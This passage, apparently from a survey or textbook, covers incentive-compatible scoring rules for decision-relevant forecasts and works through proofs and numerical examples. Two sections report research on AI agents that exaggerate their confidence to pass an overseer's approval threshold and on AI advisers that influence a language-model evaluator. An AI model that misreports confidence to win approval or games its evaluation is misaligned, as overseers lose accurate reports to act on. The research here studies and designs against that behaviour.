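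### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility results

Othman and Sandholm asked whether a better scoring rule could remove the conflict. They considered the decision rule and the scoring rule as a pair, since the reward for a report depends on both. The most demanding goal is a strictly proper pair, under which the honest report about all the actions scores strictly better than any other report. They showed that no such pair exists if the decision rule is deterministic.

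A counting argument proves it. Suppose a report gives each of two actions one of three success probabilities, say 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so there are nine possible reports. A deterministic rule assigns each report to one action, so at least five of the nine lead to the same action, which we call A. Those five contain at most three different predictions for A, so at least two of them give the same prediction for A and differ only for the other action, B. Call these two reports P and P′.

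A strictly proper pair has to give P a higher expected score than P′ if P is the truth, and a lower one if P′ is the truth. But both reports lead to action A, and A has the same success probability in both cases, so each report has the same expected score whichever is true. P therefore can't score higher than P′ in one case and lower in the other, and the pair can't be strictly proper.

A similar count works for more than two actions. The argument holds for any scoring rule, including one that depends on the whole report, the action and the outcome. The difficulty is that choosing A deterministically produces no data about B.

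Othman and Sandholm therefore turned to a weaker goal, which they called quasi-strict properness. A quasi-strictly proper pair strictly rewards honesty about the action taken and never rewards lying about the others. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the predictor must be observationally correct to get the best score, and being counterfactually correct never lowers its score. This is enough for a decision-maker who only wants to choose well, and the first theorem does not rule it out.

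Under the max rule, quasi-strict properness restricts how the score can vary with the probability of success. Suppose there are two outcomes and the scoring rule treats all actions alike. Let G(q) be an honest predictor's expected score when the decision-maker takes an action with success probability q. If A is better than B, the predictor can report honestly and expect G(q_A), or it can understate A and expect G(q_B). A pair that never rewards this lie must satisfy

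G(q_A) ≥ G(q_B) whenever q_A > q_B.

So G never falls as the probability of success rises. Strict propriety also makes G strictly convex, and a strictly convex function that never falls on [0, 1] is strictly increasing there. The predictor therefore scores higher on average when the decision-maker takes an action that is more likely to succeed.

A symmetric rule can't meet this condition because it gives an honest predictor the same expected score for a certain failure as for a certain success, so G(0) = G(1). For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which falls from 0 at q = 0 to −0.25 at q = 0.5, then rises again. The two-action example lies in the range where G falls. Therefore, no symmetric rule for a single predictor is quasi-strictly proper with the max rule. The same conflict arises with more than two outcomes, because we can compare actions that lead to one of just two outcomes, one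 better than the other.

Asymmetric scoring rules, such as the Brier score with a one-point bonus for success, can satisfy the condition. They require the decision-maker to build its preferences into the score, which is easy when it cares only about success or failure but hard when an action can affect many things.

### Lying about the action taken

Under the max rule, a strictly proper scoring rule at least makes the predictor honest about the action it steers the decision-maker towards. Some other decision rules don't guarantee even this. Boeken and colleagues give an example with the same two actions, in which the decision-maker takes B only if the report for B is at least 0.4 and the report for A is at most 0.4, and otherwise takes A.

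| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | A | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | B | −0.21 |

The earlier lie now lowers the predictor's score, because the decision-maker still takes A and the false report of 0.2 counts against the predictor. Reporting 0.4 for both actions scores better than reporting honestly. The decision-maker then takes B, which succeeds with probability 0.25, so the tested prediction is also wrong. The predictor loses 0.0225 through inaccuracy but gains 0.0625 because B is easier to predict.

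Choosing at random some of the time isn't enough to make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose the decision-maker ignores the report with probability 1/3 and picks A or B by a fair coin toss, and otherwise follows the same rule. The choice then has full support, meaning that each action always has some chance of being taken, so any prediction may be tested. The honest report now has an expected Brier score of about −0.24, compared with about −0.22 for reporting 0.4 for both actions. Lying still scores better because the report still affects how often each action is taken.

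Boeken and colleagues' second theorem generalises the example. It concerns ordinary scoring rules, which depend only on the prediction for the action taken and on the outcome. Suppose there is a hard distribution, an easy distribution and a false report about the easy one, with

honest score on the hard one < score of the false report on the easy one < honest score on the easy one.

The Brier score meets this condition in the example, where the three values are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.19. By the theorem, the scoring rule then fails to make observationally correct predictions optimal for every forecast-invariant system with a deterministic choice, and it fails in the same way for systems in which the choice has full support. In a talk on the work, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) informally describes the condition as some distributions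 being easier to forecast than others.

The proof for deterministic choice uses a decision rule that takes the easy action only if the predictor makes one particular false report about it, and takes the hard action otherwise. Honest reporting therefore leads to the hard action, but the predictor can get the easy one by making the false report and incurring a small penalty for inaccuracy.

No sensible decision-maker would adopt that rule, and the theorem doesn't show that a scoring rule fails under every decision rule. The theorem's practical importance depends on who controls the decision. Someone who sets both the score and the decision rule can avoid the bad combinations. But a public agency that pays for forecasts may have no control over how hospitals or companies act on them, and cut-offs like the one in the intensive care example are fairly common.

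### What the proofs assume

All three impossibility results concern a single predictor that maximises its expected score and knows how the decision-maker will respond. They differ in their other assumptions:

| Result | Further assumptions | What is impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Othman and Sandholm, strict properness | The choice is deterministic | Strictly rewarding honesty about every action |
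| Othman and Sandholm, quasi-strict properness | The decision-maker uses the max rule, and the score is symmetric | Strictly rewarding honesty about the action taken without ever rewarding lies about the others |
| Boeken and colleagues, second theorem | The score is an ordinary one, and the decision rule may be any deterministic rule or any rule with full support | Making honesty about the action taken optimal under all those decision rules |

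Each remedy drops at least one of these assumptions. Random choice drops determinism, so every prediction can be tested. The score also has to change, as the coin toss example shows. Dividing the score by the probability that the decision-maker gave to the action taken corrects for the report's influence on how often each action occurs.

Hudson uses more than one predictor and scores them with a zero-sum rule. The advantage of choosing an action whose outcome is easy to predict then cancels out, so the decision-maker can use a symmetric score and still choose deterministically.

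Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast on several outcomes instead of one, estimating how uncertain those outcomes were, and removing the contribution of that uncertainty from the score. This requires at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it suits a hospital with many similar patients better than a company making a single decision. In the two-action example, an honest predictor would expect a score of zero whether the decision-maker took A or B, so it would no longer gain by steering towards B but would also have no reason to prefer A.

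Paying the predictor according to the decision-maker's results keeps the single predictor and the max rule but drops symmetry. It gives the predictor a reason to prefer A. Othman and Sandholm's first theorem still applies, so the predictor has no strict incentive to be honest about the actions that the decision-maker rejects.

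## Paying one adviser by results

Othman and Sandholm found a payment rule that gives a single predictor no reason to steer the decision-maker away from the best action. The decision-maker follows the max rule. If p is the reported probability of success for the action taken, the predictor gets

1 − (1 − p)² after a success, −p² after a failure.

This is the asymmetric rule from the last section, the Brier score with a one-point bonus for success. If the true probability is q, the expected payment is

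q × (1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − q) × p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

An honest predictor therefore expects a payment of q², which rises with the chance of success. In the two-action example, the honest report leads to A and an expected payment of 0.25. The earlier lie, reporting 0.2 for A, leads to B and an expected payment of 0.0625. If the predictor instead exaggerates B's chance of success to 0.6, the error reduces the expected payment by another 0.1225, to −0.06.

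The formula also shows that no other lie helps. The predictor's expected payment is at most q² for the action taken, whatever it reports, and so at most q² for the best action. It can reach that maximum only by steering the decision-maker to the best action and giving the correct probability for it, so the rule is quasi-strictly proper. In the intensive care example, the false report that kept patients from getting extra care would now cut the predictor's expected payment from 0.64 to 0.01, because the chance of survival falls from 0.8 to 0.1 without that care.

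### Shares at a rising price

The payment rule is equivalent to selling the predictor shares in the project. Suppose each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and a predictor who reports p buys 2p shares for a total of p². It gains 2p − p², which equals 1 − (1 − p)², if the project succeeds, and loses p² if it fails. The marginal price per share rises as the predictor buys more, and reaches p once it holds 2p shares. A predictor who believes the probability of success is 0.5 keeps buying until this price reaches 0.5, so its purchases reveal its belief. Its shares also give it an interest in the project's success.

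Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* extends this idea to outcomes of any kind. The predictor is an adviser who recommends one action and predicts what will happen if the decision-maker takes it. The decision-maker follows the recommendation and pays the adviser according to the prediction and the outcome. The decision-maker values each outcome by a number, such as profit, called its utility, and wants the highest expected utility. A payment rule is proper in this setting if an honest recommendation with an honest prediction is always among the adviser's best reports.

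Apart from some edge cases, every proper rule gives or sells the adviser shares in the decision-maker's utility, at prices that don't depend on the action. The simplest rule gives the adviser a fixed share of the profit, such as 1%. The adviser then wants to recommend the best action but has no reason to predict its profit correctly. Selling further shares at a rising price provides that reason, because the adviser stops buying when the price equals the expected profit. The adviser can never hold a negative number of shares, since an adviser who had sold the project short would profit from recommending the worst action.

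Payment must also increase linearly with utility. Suppose an adviser is paid e^u for a utility of u. A safe action gives a utility of 1 for certain, and a risky one gives 0 or 1.9 with equal probability. The safe action has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.95, but the adviser's expected payment is about 2.7 for the safe action and 3.8 for the risky one.

Unlike zero-sum scoring, all these rules require the decision-maker to put a value on the outcome. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

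### Why the adviser reveals only the expected utility

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected utility, but not about anything else in the distribution of that action's outcomes. Suppose one project makes a profit of 50 for certain and another makes 0 or 100 with equal probability. If an honest adviser expected more pay from the safe project, it would still expect more after a tiny improvement to the risky one, and would then recommend the safe project even though the risky one was better. The same argument rules out higher expected pay from the risky project. An honest adviser must therefore expect the same pay from any two projects with the same expected utility.

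The adviser can therefore misdescribe the project without losing money. For a fixed report, the expected payment is an average of the payments for each outcome, weighted by the true probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. Suppose the report has an expected profit of 50. Honesty earns the same expected payment under every true distribution with that expected profit. The fixed report can't earn more than this, and it earns exactly this when it is true. A linear function that reaches its maximum in the interior of a region is constant there. So if the report gives every outcome some probability, it earns the same whichever of these distributions is the true one. An adviser who knows that the profit will be exactly 50 can report equal chances of 0, 50 and 100 and expect the same pay as for an honest report.

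When there are only two outcomes, the expected utility determines the probability of success, so learning only the expected utility loses no information. With more outcomes, a company can learn which project has the highest expected profit without learning how likely that project is to bankrupt it.

The adviser can still earn an ordinary score for predicting things that the choice doesn't affect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's full model, the decision-maker will see some private evidence before acting, and the adviser recommends an action for each possible piece of evidence. The decision-maker can add a Brier score for predicting the evidence, since no recommendation can change it.

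### When a full forecast is possible

A decision-maker can get an honest forecast of the whole distribution if it knows that no two actions are close in value. Boeken and colleagues prove this in their fourth theorem. They scale both the utility and a strictly proper score to run from 0 to 1, and assume that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some known Δ. The predictor gets

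utility of the outcome + Δ × score for the prediction about the action taken.

By steering towards an action that is easier to predict, the predictor can gain at most Δ from the second term, but it loses more than Δ from the first. It therefore steers towards the best action, and the second term makes it report its actual beliefs about that action. In the two-action example, let success have utility 1, let Δ be 0.2, and let the score be one plus the Brier score. The predictor expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 from A and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41 from B.

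This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose rules have to work for every belief the adviser might hold, including that two actions are almost equally good. If the gap between the actions is smaller than the decision-maker thinks, the adviser may steer again. Suppose A gives a utility of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B gives 0.48 for certain. With Δ = 0.2 and a Brier score scaled to run from 0 to 1, the adviser expects 0.65 from A and 0.68 from B, so it prefers B.

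The damage is limited, though, because the second term is worth at most Δ, so the predictor never gains by steering towards an action that is worse than the best one by more than Δ. A decision-maker that doesn't know the gap could choose a small Δ and accept a loss of up to that size, but the reward for accuracy would be small too. Boeken and colleagues suggest the rule for deciding whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation. It is less suited to long lists of options. With 101 actions, at least two must have expected utilities within 0.01 of each other, so Δ would have to be below 0.01.

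Some decision-makers don't maximise expected utility. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) examines which of them can still pay a single adviser to name the action they would prefer. Apart from a technical condition, they can do so exactly when a convex function G of the distribution over outcomes represents their preferences. This means that G is higher for whichever of two distributions they strictly prefer, and that its value for a mixture of two distributions is never above the average of its values for each, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

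The condition is sufficient because any such G yields a proper scoring rule under which an honest adviser expects G(q) from an action with distribution q. The adviser then ranks the actions as the decision-maker would, without knowing anything about the decision-maker's preferences beyond the payment rule. The condition is also necessary because the adviser picks the report with the highest expected payment. Each report's expected payment is linear in the true probabilities, so the adviser's expected payment is a maximum of linear functions, which is always convex.

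Expected utility is linear and therefore convex, so decision-makers who maximize it pass the test. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients fails if she thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose either patient. Under any payment rule, the adviser's expected pay from the coin toss is at most the average of its pay from the two direct choices. At least one direct choice therefore pays it at least as well, so it has no strict incentive to recommend the toss.

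If G is strictly convex, the adviser also reports the whole distribution honestly. The ordinary Brier score is one such rule, but it serves a decision-maker who only wants a predictable outcome. Boeken and colleagues' rule adds a small preference for predictability to expected utility, and the known gap ensures that this doesn't change which action ranks first.

### One adviser recommends and another forecasts

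A decision-maker with two advisers can avoid the limit on what one adviser reveals by giving them different jobs:

1. The first adviser recommends an action.
2. The decision-maker commits to that action.
3. The second adviser forecasts its outcome.
4. After the outcome, the first adviser gets a share of the utility and the second gets a strictly proper score.

In the two-action example, the first adviser recommends A because a share of A's results is worth twice as much as the same share of B's. The second adviser would get a better Brier score if the decision-maker took B, but the choice has already been made, so its best option is to report 0.5 for A. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a similar split in an example where one adviser may know the best action and the other knows the outcome distributions.

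The two advisers don't need to have the same information, but the procedure doesn't combine what they know. If the second adviser knows that the recommended action will fail, the decision-maker finds out only after committing to it. If a bad forecast could reverse the decision, the second adviser would have a reason to understate how well A would turn out so that B is chosen instead. If it predicted the outcome of every action before the first adviser spoke, it could try to mislead the first adviser.

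The advisers might also collude. If both get payments on the scale used so far, moving from A to B costs the first adviser 0.25 and gains the second only about 0.06, too little to cover the first adviser's loss. If the second adviser's score counted ten times as much, its gain would be about 0.6, enough to bribe the first adviser to recommend B.

### How large a share to offer

An adviser who already knows which action is best will recommend it for even a tiny share of the profit, such as a trillionth. The size of the share matters when the adviser has to do costly research first. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that doesn't know what research its adviser could do, what it would cost or what it might find. The company also can't check whether the adviser did the research or reported it honestly.

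They define regret as the difference between what the company earns and what it would earn if it knew everything the adviser knows about the possible research, could order the best of it and had to cover only the cost. They use a difference rather than a ratio because no contract can guarantee the company a fixed fraction of those ideal earnings. To get research that costs nearly as much as it is worth, the company would have to promise the adviser almost all of the research's value, and would then keep almost nothing when the research was cheap.

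Suppose the best research would raise expected profit by 100, from a starting point of zero, and the adviser gets a share α of the profit. Two cases determine the worst regret:

- If the research is free, the adviser does it and takes 100α, which the company would have kept under the benchmark.
- If the research costs slightly more than 100α, the adviser doesn't do it. The company earns nothing, but the benchmark is almost 100(1 − α).

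Setting α to one half makes the larger of the two figures as small as possible and limits the regret to 50. With a 10% share, the adviser would turn down research costing 11, and the company would miss a net gain of 89.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no contract has a lower worst-case regret than the half share, even if it also scores forecasts, and that no other contract matches it. To match it, a contract must keep the adviser's expected pay to at most 50 in case research is free, but must also cover research that costs just under 50. The adviser must therefore expect exactly 50 from any findings that raise expected profit to 100, however risky the project is, and only a payment proportional to profit ensures this.

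With n advisers, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit. Four advisers would together receive 80% of the profit, and the regret could also reach 80% of the research's value. Even this bound assumes that the advisers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the company.

Half the profit is a lot to pay for advice, but a company can offer a smaller share if it knows that research costs little relative to its value. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend an earlier bound by Chassang and Carroll. For a single adviser who receives a share α of the profit, that bound guarantees the company at least (1 − α)(v − c/α), where v and c are the value and cost of whichever available research makes v − c/α largest. If the company knows that the best research costs at most 1% of its value, a 10% share guarantees the company at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of that value.

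Contracts of this type also have the best guarantees when the employer hires someone to do the work rather than advise on it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes two such results. In Carroll's result, the employer knows only some of the actions the worker could take. In Dütting and colleagues' result, the employer knows the cost and expected reward of each action but not the full distribution of rewards. A straight share is a natural choice when the employer knows little, because its incentives don't depend on the details the employer doesn't know.

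An adviser paid a straight share also bears part of any loss. If the adviser discovers that every project will lose money, it would rather withdraw, and it may be unable to pay its part of the loss. Neither problem arises if the company can always decline all the projects and earn zero.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about its pay, but it may also care which action is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 0.5, and the forecaster values that choice at 0.1. If the forecaster believes the chance is 0.4, an honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.24.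 A report just above 0.5 has an expected score of about −0.25 but also gains the forecaster 0.1, for a total of about −0.15, so the forecaster does better by lying.

Boutilier proposes subtracting the adviser's private benefit from its payment. The mayor pays the Brier score and deducts 0.1 if the ceremony takes place in the hall. The deduction cancels the benefit, leaving the adviser with a strictly proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the adviser's benefit from the decision. The mayor must promise the right deduction for whatever decision follows, but doesn't have to reveal the 0.5 threshold in advance.

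The forecaster might refuse to take part, since the Brier score is never positive. Adding 0.35 to every payment removes this problem. An honest forecaster then expects at least 0.1 in total, whatever the chance of rain, which is as much as it could get by staying silent if the hall were chosen. Boutilier recommends choosing advisers whose interests are small or close to the decision-maker's, because they need less compensation.

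Boutilier assumes the decision doesn't affect the event, so the forecast always gets tested. The deduction also works with payment by results, because it depends only on the action taken. Suppose the adviser in the two-action example privately gains 0.3 if the decision-maker takes B. Under the asymmetric rule, the adviser expects 0.25 from A and 0.3625 from B, so it recommends B. Deducting 0.3 whenever the decision-maker takes B restores the honest recommendation. Doubling the payments would also work here, but no fixed multiple works for every pair of actions, since two actions can be arbitrarily close.

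The deduction requires the decision-maker to know the size of the stake. If it knows each private benefit to within δ, the adviser can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the decision-maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the lower end. For example, if the mayor knows only that the forecaster's stake is between 0.09 and 0.10 and deducts 0.09, the forecaster has at most 0.01 to gain. Under the Brier score, it loses more than that by misreporting by more than 0.1. The forecaster will therefore mislead the mayor only when the true chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.5, where the two venues are close in value.

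An AI system can have a similar stake in getting permission to act. In Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, an agent reports its confidence that an action will succeed, and an overseer lets it go ahead if the confidence reaches a threshold. The agent's reward combines a Brier score for its confidence with a bonus for approved actions. If the bonus is worth g relative to the weight on the Brier score, the agent exaggerates whenever

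g > (threshold − true probability)².

With a threshold of 0.9 and g = 0.04, an agent whose true chance of success is anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9.

The trilemma is that when the most useful action is too unreliable to pass the threshold, the agent can't choose it, report its confidence accurately and act without human help all at once. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an accurate report on such an action falls below the threshold. The formula for the exaggeration is more useful, because an overseer can use it to adjust the threshold. An overseer that wants to approve actions with at least a 0.7 chance of success can set the threshold at 0.9 to offset the agent's exaggeration. This adjustment works only if the bonus g is the same for every task and at most 0.09, since with a larger bonus some agents with confidence below 0.7 would claim certainty.

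Checking the agent's record is slow because smaller exaggerations take more observations to detect, in proportion to one over the square of the exaggeration. About 600 tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with error rates of 5%, but an exaggeration of 0.01 could take 100 times as many. Lovén and colleagues also tested language models in 540 configurations, using a method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results supported all five of their hypotheses and held up in two further families of models.

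Boutilier's deduction would cancel the bonus, but in this model the overseer can set only the score and the approval rule. Lovén and colleagues propose two other solutions. One is to enforce honest reporting and pass tasks that fall below the threshold to a trusted person or system. The other is to have one part of the system choose the action and a separate critic, with no stake in approval, report the confidence, which resembles the division between recommending and forecasting. The critic needs the same information as the first part. Its errors matter most near the threshold, where even a small one can let an unreliable action through.

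### When the adviser can influence the evaluation

Payment by results assumes that the adviser can't influence how the decision-maker measures the results. This may be false if a language model reads the adviser's report and then judges how well the advice worked. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a separation called settlement factorization, in which the report may influence the decision but not the evaluation that determines the adviser's pay.

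Della Penna's example is a marketplace where AI agents offer to migrate a company's software to a new system. Their reports contain plans, forecasts and claims about their skills. The company may combine the plans or reject them, and it pays each agent according to evidence from other sources, such as hidden tests, later audits or other agents' reports. An agent can therefore earn a reward for good advice the company didn't follow. However, an auditor has to judge a rejected plan without seeing its results, and Della Penna acknowledges that the evaluator's quality remains a separate problem.

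He proves that honest advice remains optimal if

γ > D + 2Lε.

γ is how much more the adviser expects from honesty than from its best lie when it can't influence the evaluation, and D measures its outside interest in the decision. L is the most that a different evaluation could change its pay, and ε is the most that its report can shift the probabilities of the possible evaluations. Half of 2Lε comes from manipulating the evaluation, and the other half from tailoring the report to a biased evaluator.

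Larger payments can overcome an outside interest but not a compromised evaluator. Suppose γ = 0.3, D = 0.05, L = 1 and ε = 0.2, so the condition fails because 0.3 is less than 0.45. Multiplying all payments by ten raises γ to 3, but it also raises L to 10 and the right-hand side to 4.05, so the condition still fails. With the original payments, using an independent evaluation in a randomly chosen half of cases would halve ε. If γ stayed the same, the condition would then hold, because 0.3 is greater than 0.25.

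## Scoring predictors against each other

Payment by results requires the decision-maker to value the outcome, and it gives a single adviser no reason to reveal more than the best action and its expected utility. Hudson avoids both problems by asking at least two predictors about every action and paying each according to how much better it predicts than the others. The decision-maker can then use a symmetric score, always take the best action, and learn the whole distribution of that action's outcomes. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action. If one predictor knows more than the others, it may again gain by steering the decision.

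### How the rule cancels the reward for steering

The payment is the same zero-sum score that replaced the auditor in the bank-run example. It now applies to the predictions for the action taken:

payment = the predictor's own score − the average score of the other predictors.

The underlying score can be any symmetric, strictly proper rule. Each predictor's score is added to its own payment, and the same amount in total is subtracted from its rivals' payments, so the payments always add up to zero. With the log score, the decision-maker also has to forbid reports of zero, because if two predictors both gave probability zero to the outcome that occurred, both would score −∞ and the difference would be undefined.

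Suppose there are two predictors and two outcomes, and the decision-maker uses the Brier score. If the action taken succeeds with probability q, and the predictors gave it probabilities p₁ and p₂, predictor 1 expects

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The uncertainty term q(1 − q) cancels because it is the same for both predictors. In the two-action example, moving from A to B raises every honest predictor's expected Brier score from −0.25 to about −0.19, so the difference between two honest predictors stays zero. For the same reason, they gain nothing by steering towards an action that is hard to predict.

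The payment works like a bet between the predictors. Suppose a share pays 1 if the action succeeds. Under the Brier score, the predictor with the higher report in effect buys shares from the other at a price midway between their reports. The number of shares is twice the gap between the reports, so predictors who agree about an action don't bet on it. If the decision-maker takes A and the reports for A are 0.5 and 0.2, the first predictor buys 0.6 shares at 0.35 each. It gains 0.39 if A succeeds and loses 0.21 if A fails. Since A succeeds half the time, its expected gain is 0.09, which matches the formula.

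Human predictors would probably want a fee to enter a contest in which they expect to earn nothing. The decision-maker can add a fixed amount to every payment without changing anyone's incentives.

### Every equilibrium score is zero

Hudson's proofs rely on a lemma: in any equilibrium, every predictor's expected payment is exactly zero.

To prove this, suppose a predictor reports honestly about every action. Its report may affect which action the decision-maker takes, but whichever action that is, a proper score gives the honest prediction at least as high an expected score as any rival's. The honest predictor's expected payment is therefore at least zero. In an equilibrium, no predictor can do better by changing its report, so every predictor's expected payment must already be at least zero. Since the payments add up to zero, each predictor's expected payment is exactly zero.

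By the lemma, a set of reports is not an equilibrium if any predictor could expect a positive payment by changing its report.

It is an equilibrium for all predictors to be honest under any decision rule, because no predictor can beat honest rivals on any action. But there may be other equilibria in which the decision-maker takes a worse action, and the decision rule has to eliminate these.

### The main theorem

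Under the optimistic rule, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable prediction any predictor made for it, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that, with two or more predictors and a zero-sum score, in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and every predictor reports the truth about that action.

**In equilibrium, no action looks better than the best action really is.** Suppose one did. The decision-maker would then take an action, X, whose most favourable prediction is better than the truth about the best action. That prediction must be false. If predictor 1 made it, predictor 2 can report the truth about X, and the decision-maker will still take X because it goes by the most favourable prediction. Predictor 2 is then more accurate than predictor 1 and expects a positive payment, so by the lemma the original reports were not an equilibrium.

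In the two-action example, suppose both predictors report 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. The decision-maker takes B, and both predictors expect a score of zero. If predictor 2 lowers its report for B to 0.25, the decision-maker still takes B because predictor 1 reports 0.6, and predictor 2's expected score rises to 0.35², or 0.1225.

**The best action does not look worse than it is.** Suppose predictor 1 understates how good the best action is. Predictor 2 can report the truth about that action. We already know that no other prediction looks better than this truthful one, so the decision-maker takes the best action. Predictor 2 again expects a positive payment, because predictor 1 was wrong about the action taken.

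In the example, suppose both predictors tell the lie that benefited a single predictor, reporting 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The decision-maker takes B, both predictors are right about B, and both expect a score of zero. If predictor 2 now raises its report for A to 0.5, the decision-maker takes A and predictor 2 expects a score of 0.3², or 0.09. In the intensive care example, if both predictors claim a 95% risk of death with extra care, either one can report the true figure of 20% instead. The patient then gets the care, and the predictor that reported the true figure expects a score of about 0.56.

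Both halves also hold with more than two outcomes, and the predictors have to get the whole distribution right for the action taken. If that action is certain to make a profit of 50, a predictor that reports equal chances of 0, 50 and 100 loses two thirds of a point against an honest rival under a zero-sum Brier score. The same report carried no penalty for an adviser paid by results.

The combination is quasi-strictly proper in Othman and Sandholm's sense. They had shown that no symmetric score can achieve this with a single predictor and the max rule. Reports about rejected actions can still be wrong. If both predictors gave B a probability of 0.4, the decision-maker would still take A, and neither predictor could gain by correcting the figure. The theorem also doesn't cover how the predictors would find an equilibrium.

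### Whom to believe when predictors disagree

The optimistic rule works because a predictor that knows the best action is better than rival predictors claim can always get the decision-maker to take it by telling the truth. A predictor that exaggerates makes the decision-maker more likely to test the exaggeration.

A pessimistic decision-maker, who believes the least favourable prediction for each action, would give every predictor a veto. Suppose A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, but both predictors report 0 for A and 0.25 for B. If predictor 2 corrects its report for A to 0.5, the decision-maker still believes predictor 1's report of 0 and takes B. If predictor 2 also reports 0 for B, the two actions tie. When the decision-maker breaks ties in favour of B, neither predictor can get A chosen by changing only its own report, so the false reports about A persist.

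Always believing the same predictor doesn't work either. Suppose the decision-maker believes only predictor 1, who reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, while predictor 2 is honest. The decision-maker takes B, and both predictors expect a score of zero. Predictor 2 can't influence the choice, and predictor 1 can't expect more than zero against an honest rival, so neither has a reason to change its report.

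The optimistic rule may be hard to follow in practice, though. If one adviser predicts success and another predicts disaster, the decision-maker has to ignore the warning. By the theorem, advisers in equilibrium don't disagree this way about the action taken, but real advisers may not be in equilibrium. Hudson acknowledges that a decision-maker may be unwilling to ignore half the information.

#### Averaging two predictions

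A decision-maker who wants to use every report can average the predictions for each action and take the action with the best average. Hudson proves that this works with two predictors if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. The axiom says that if you prefer one distribution to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportions. People who maximise expected utility satisfy the axiom, and so do people with lexicographic preferences, who compare options on the most important criterion and use the next only to break ties. A doctor who would rather toss a coin than choose between two equally sick patients violates the axiom.

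One way to prove the result is to show that either predictor can always expose the other's error:

- Suppose predictor 1 makes some action look better than the best action really is. Let X be the action it ranks highest. Predictor 2 reports the true distribution of X for every action. By independence, the averages then rank the actions exactly as predictor 1 does, so the decision-maker takes X, about which only predictor 2 is right.
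- Suppose instead that predictor 1 only understates the best action. Predictor 2 reports the truth about that action and, for every other action, copies predictor 1's false prediction for the best one. Every average then contains that false prediction. For the best action, the other half of the average is the truth. For any other action, it is predictor 1's prediction for that action, which is no better than the truth about the best one. The decision-maker therefore takes the best action, and predictor 2 expects a positive payment.

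The correction sometimes has to include a lie. Suppose predictor 1 reports 0 for A and 0.3 for B. If predictor 2 honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the averages are 0.25 for A and 0.275 for B, so the decision-maker takes B. If predictor 2 instead reports 0.5 for A and 0 for B, the averages are 0.25 and 0.15, so the decision-maker takes A, and the false report about B does not lower predictor 2's score.

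With three or more predictors, one may not be able to change the decision alone. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, and all three predictors report 0.05 for A and 0.6 for B. Even if one predictor instead reports 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages are about 0.37 and 0.40, so the decision-maker still takes B. No predictor can gain by changing its report, so this is an equilibrium in which the decision-maker takes the wrong action.

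Two of the three predictors could break it by both reporting 0.9 for A. The average for A would rise to about 0.62, the decision-maker would take A, and each of the two would expect a score of about 0.36, which would come out of the third predictor's score. The first version of Hudson's paper, from December 2024, proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups can coordinate in this way. The proof uses strong equilibria, in which no group can change its reports so that at least one member gains and none loses.

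The same version proposes usually averaging all the reports but occasionally leaving out one predictor at random, and states that this works for any number of predictors without coordination. The example with three predictors shows that this can fail. Suppose the decision-maker leaves someone out 1% of the time. A single predictor can then bring about A only when one of its rivals is left out, and only if its report for A exceeds its report for B by more than 0.55, which requires a report below 0.45 for B. The decision-maker still takes B more than 99% of the time, so this false report lowers the predictor's expected score by at least 0.022, while the rare cases in which the decision-maker takes A raise it by at most 0.005. Leaving someone out 10% of the time would break this equilibrium, but with a fourth predictor the same equilibrium would survive, because three predictors would remain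 and one can't outweigh the other two. The 2025 version, published at the AI conference AAAI, does not include this rule.

#### Believing one predictor at random

The decision-maker can also pick a predictor at random and take the action that ranks highest under that predictor's report. Hudson proves that this works with two or more predictors, without assuming the independence axiom.

Suppose the reports are in equilibrium and predictor 2 switches to complete honesty. Its expected payment is then at least zero whichever predictor the decision-maker believes. By the lemma, its overall expected payment can't be positive, so it must be exactly zero in each case. If the decision-maker believes predictor 2, it takes the best action, so predictor 1 must be right about that action. If the decision-maker believes predictor 1, it takes the action predictor 1 ranks first, so predictor 1 must also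 be right about that action. Since predictor 1 is right about both, it can't rank another action above the best one. The same argument applies to every pair of predictors, so they all rank the best action first and the random draw doesn't affect the decision.

In the earlier case, both predictors falsely claim that A is certain to fail and honestly report 0.25 for B. The table shows the best that one of them can do under each rule.

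| Decision rule | Its best report for A and B | Action taken | Its expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | 0.25 |
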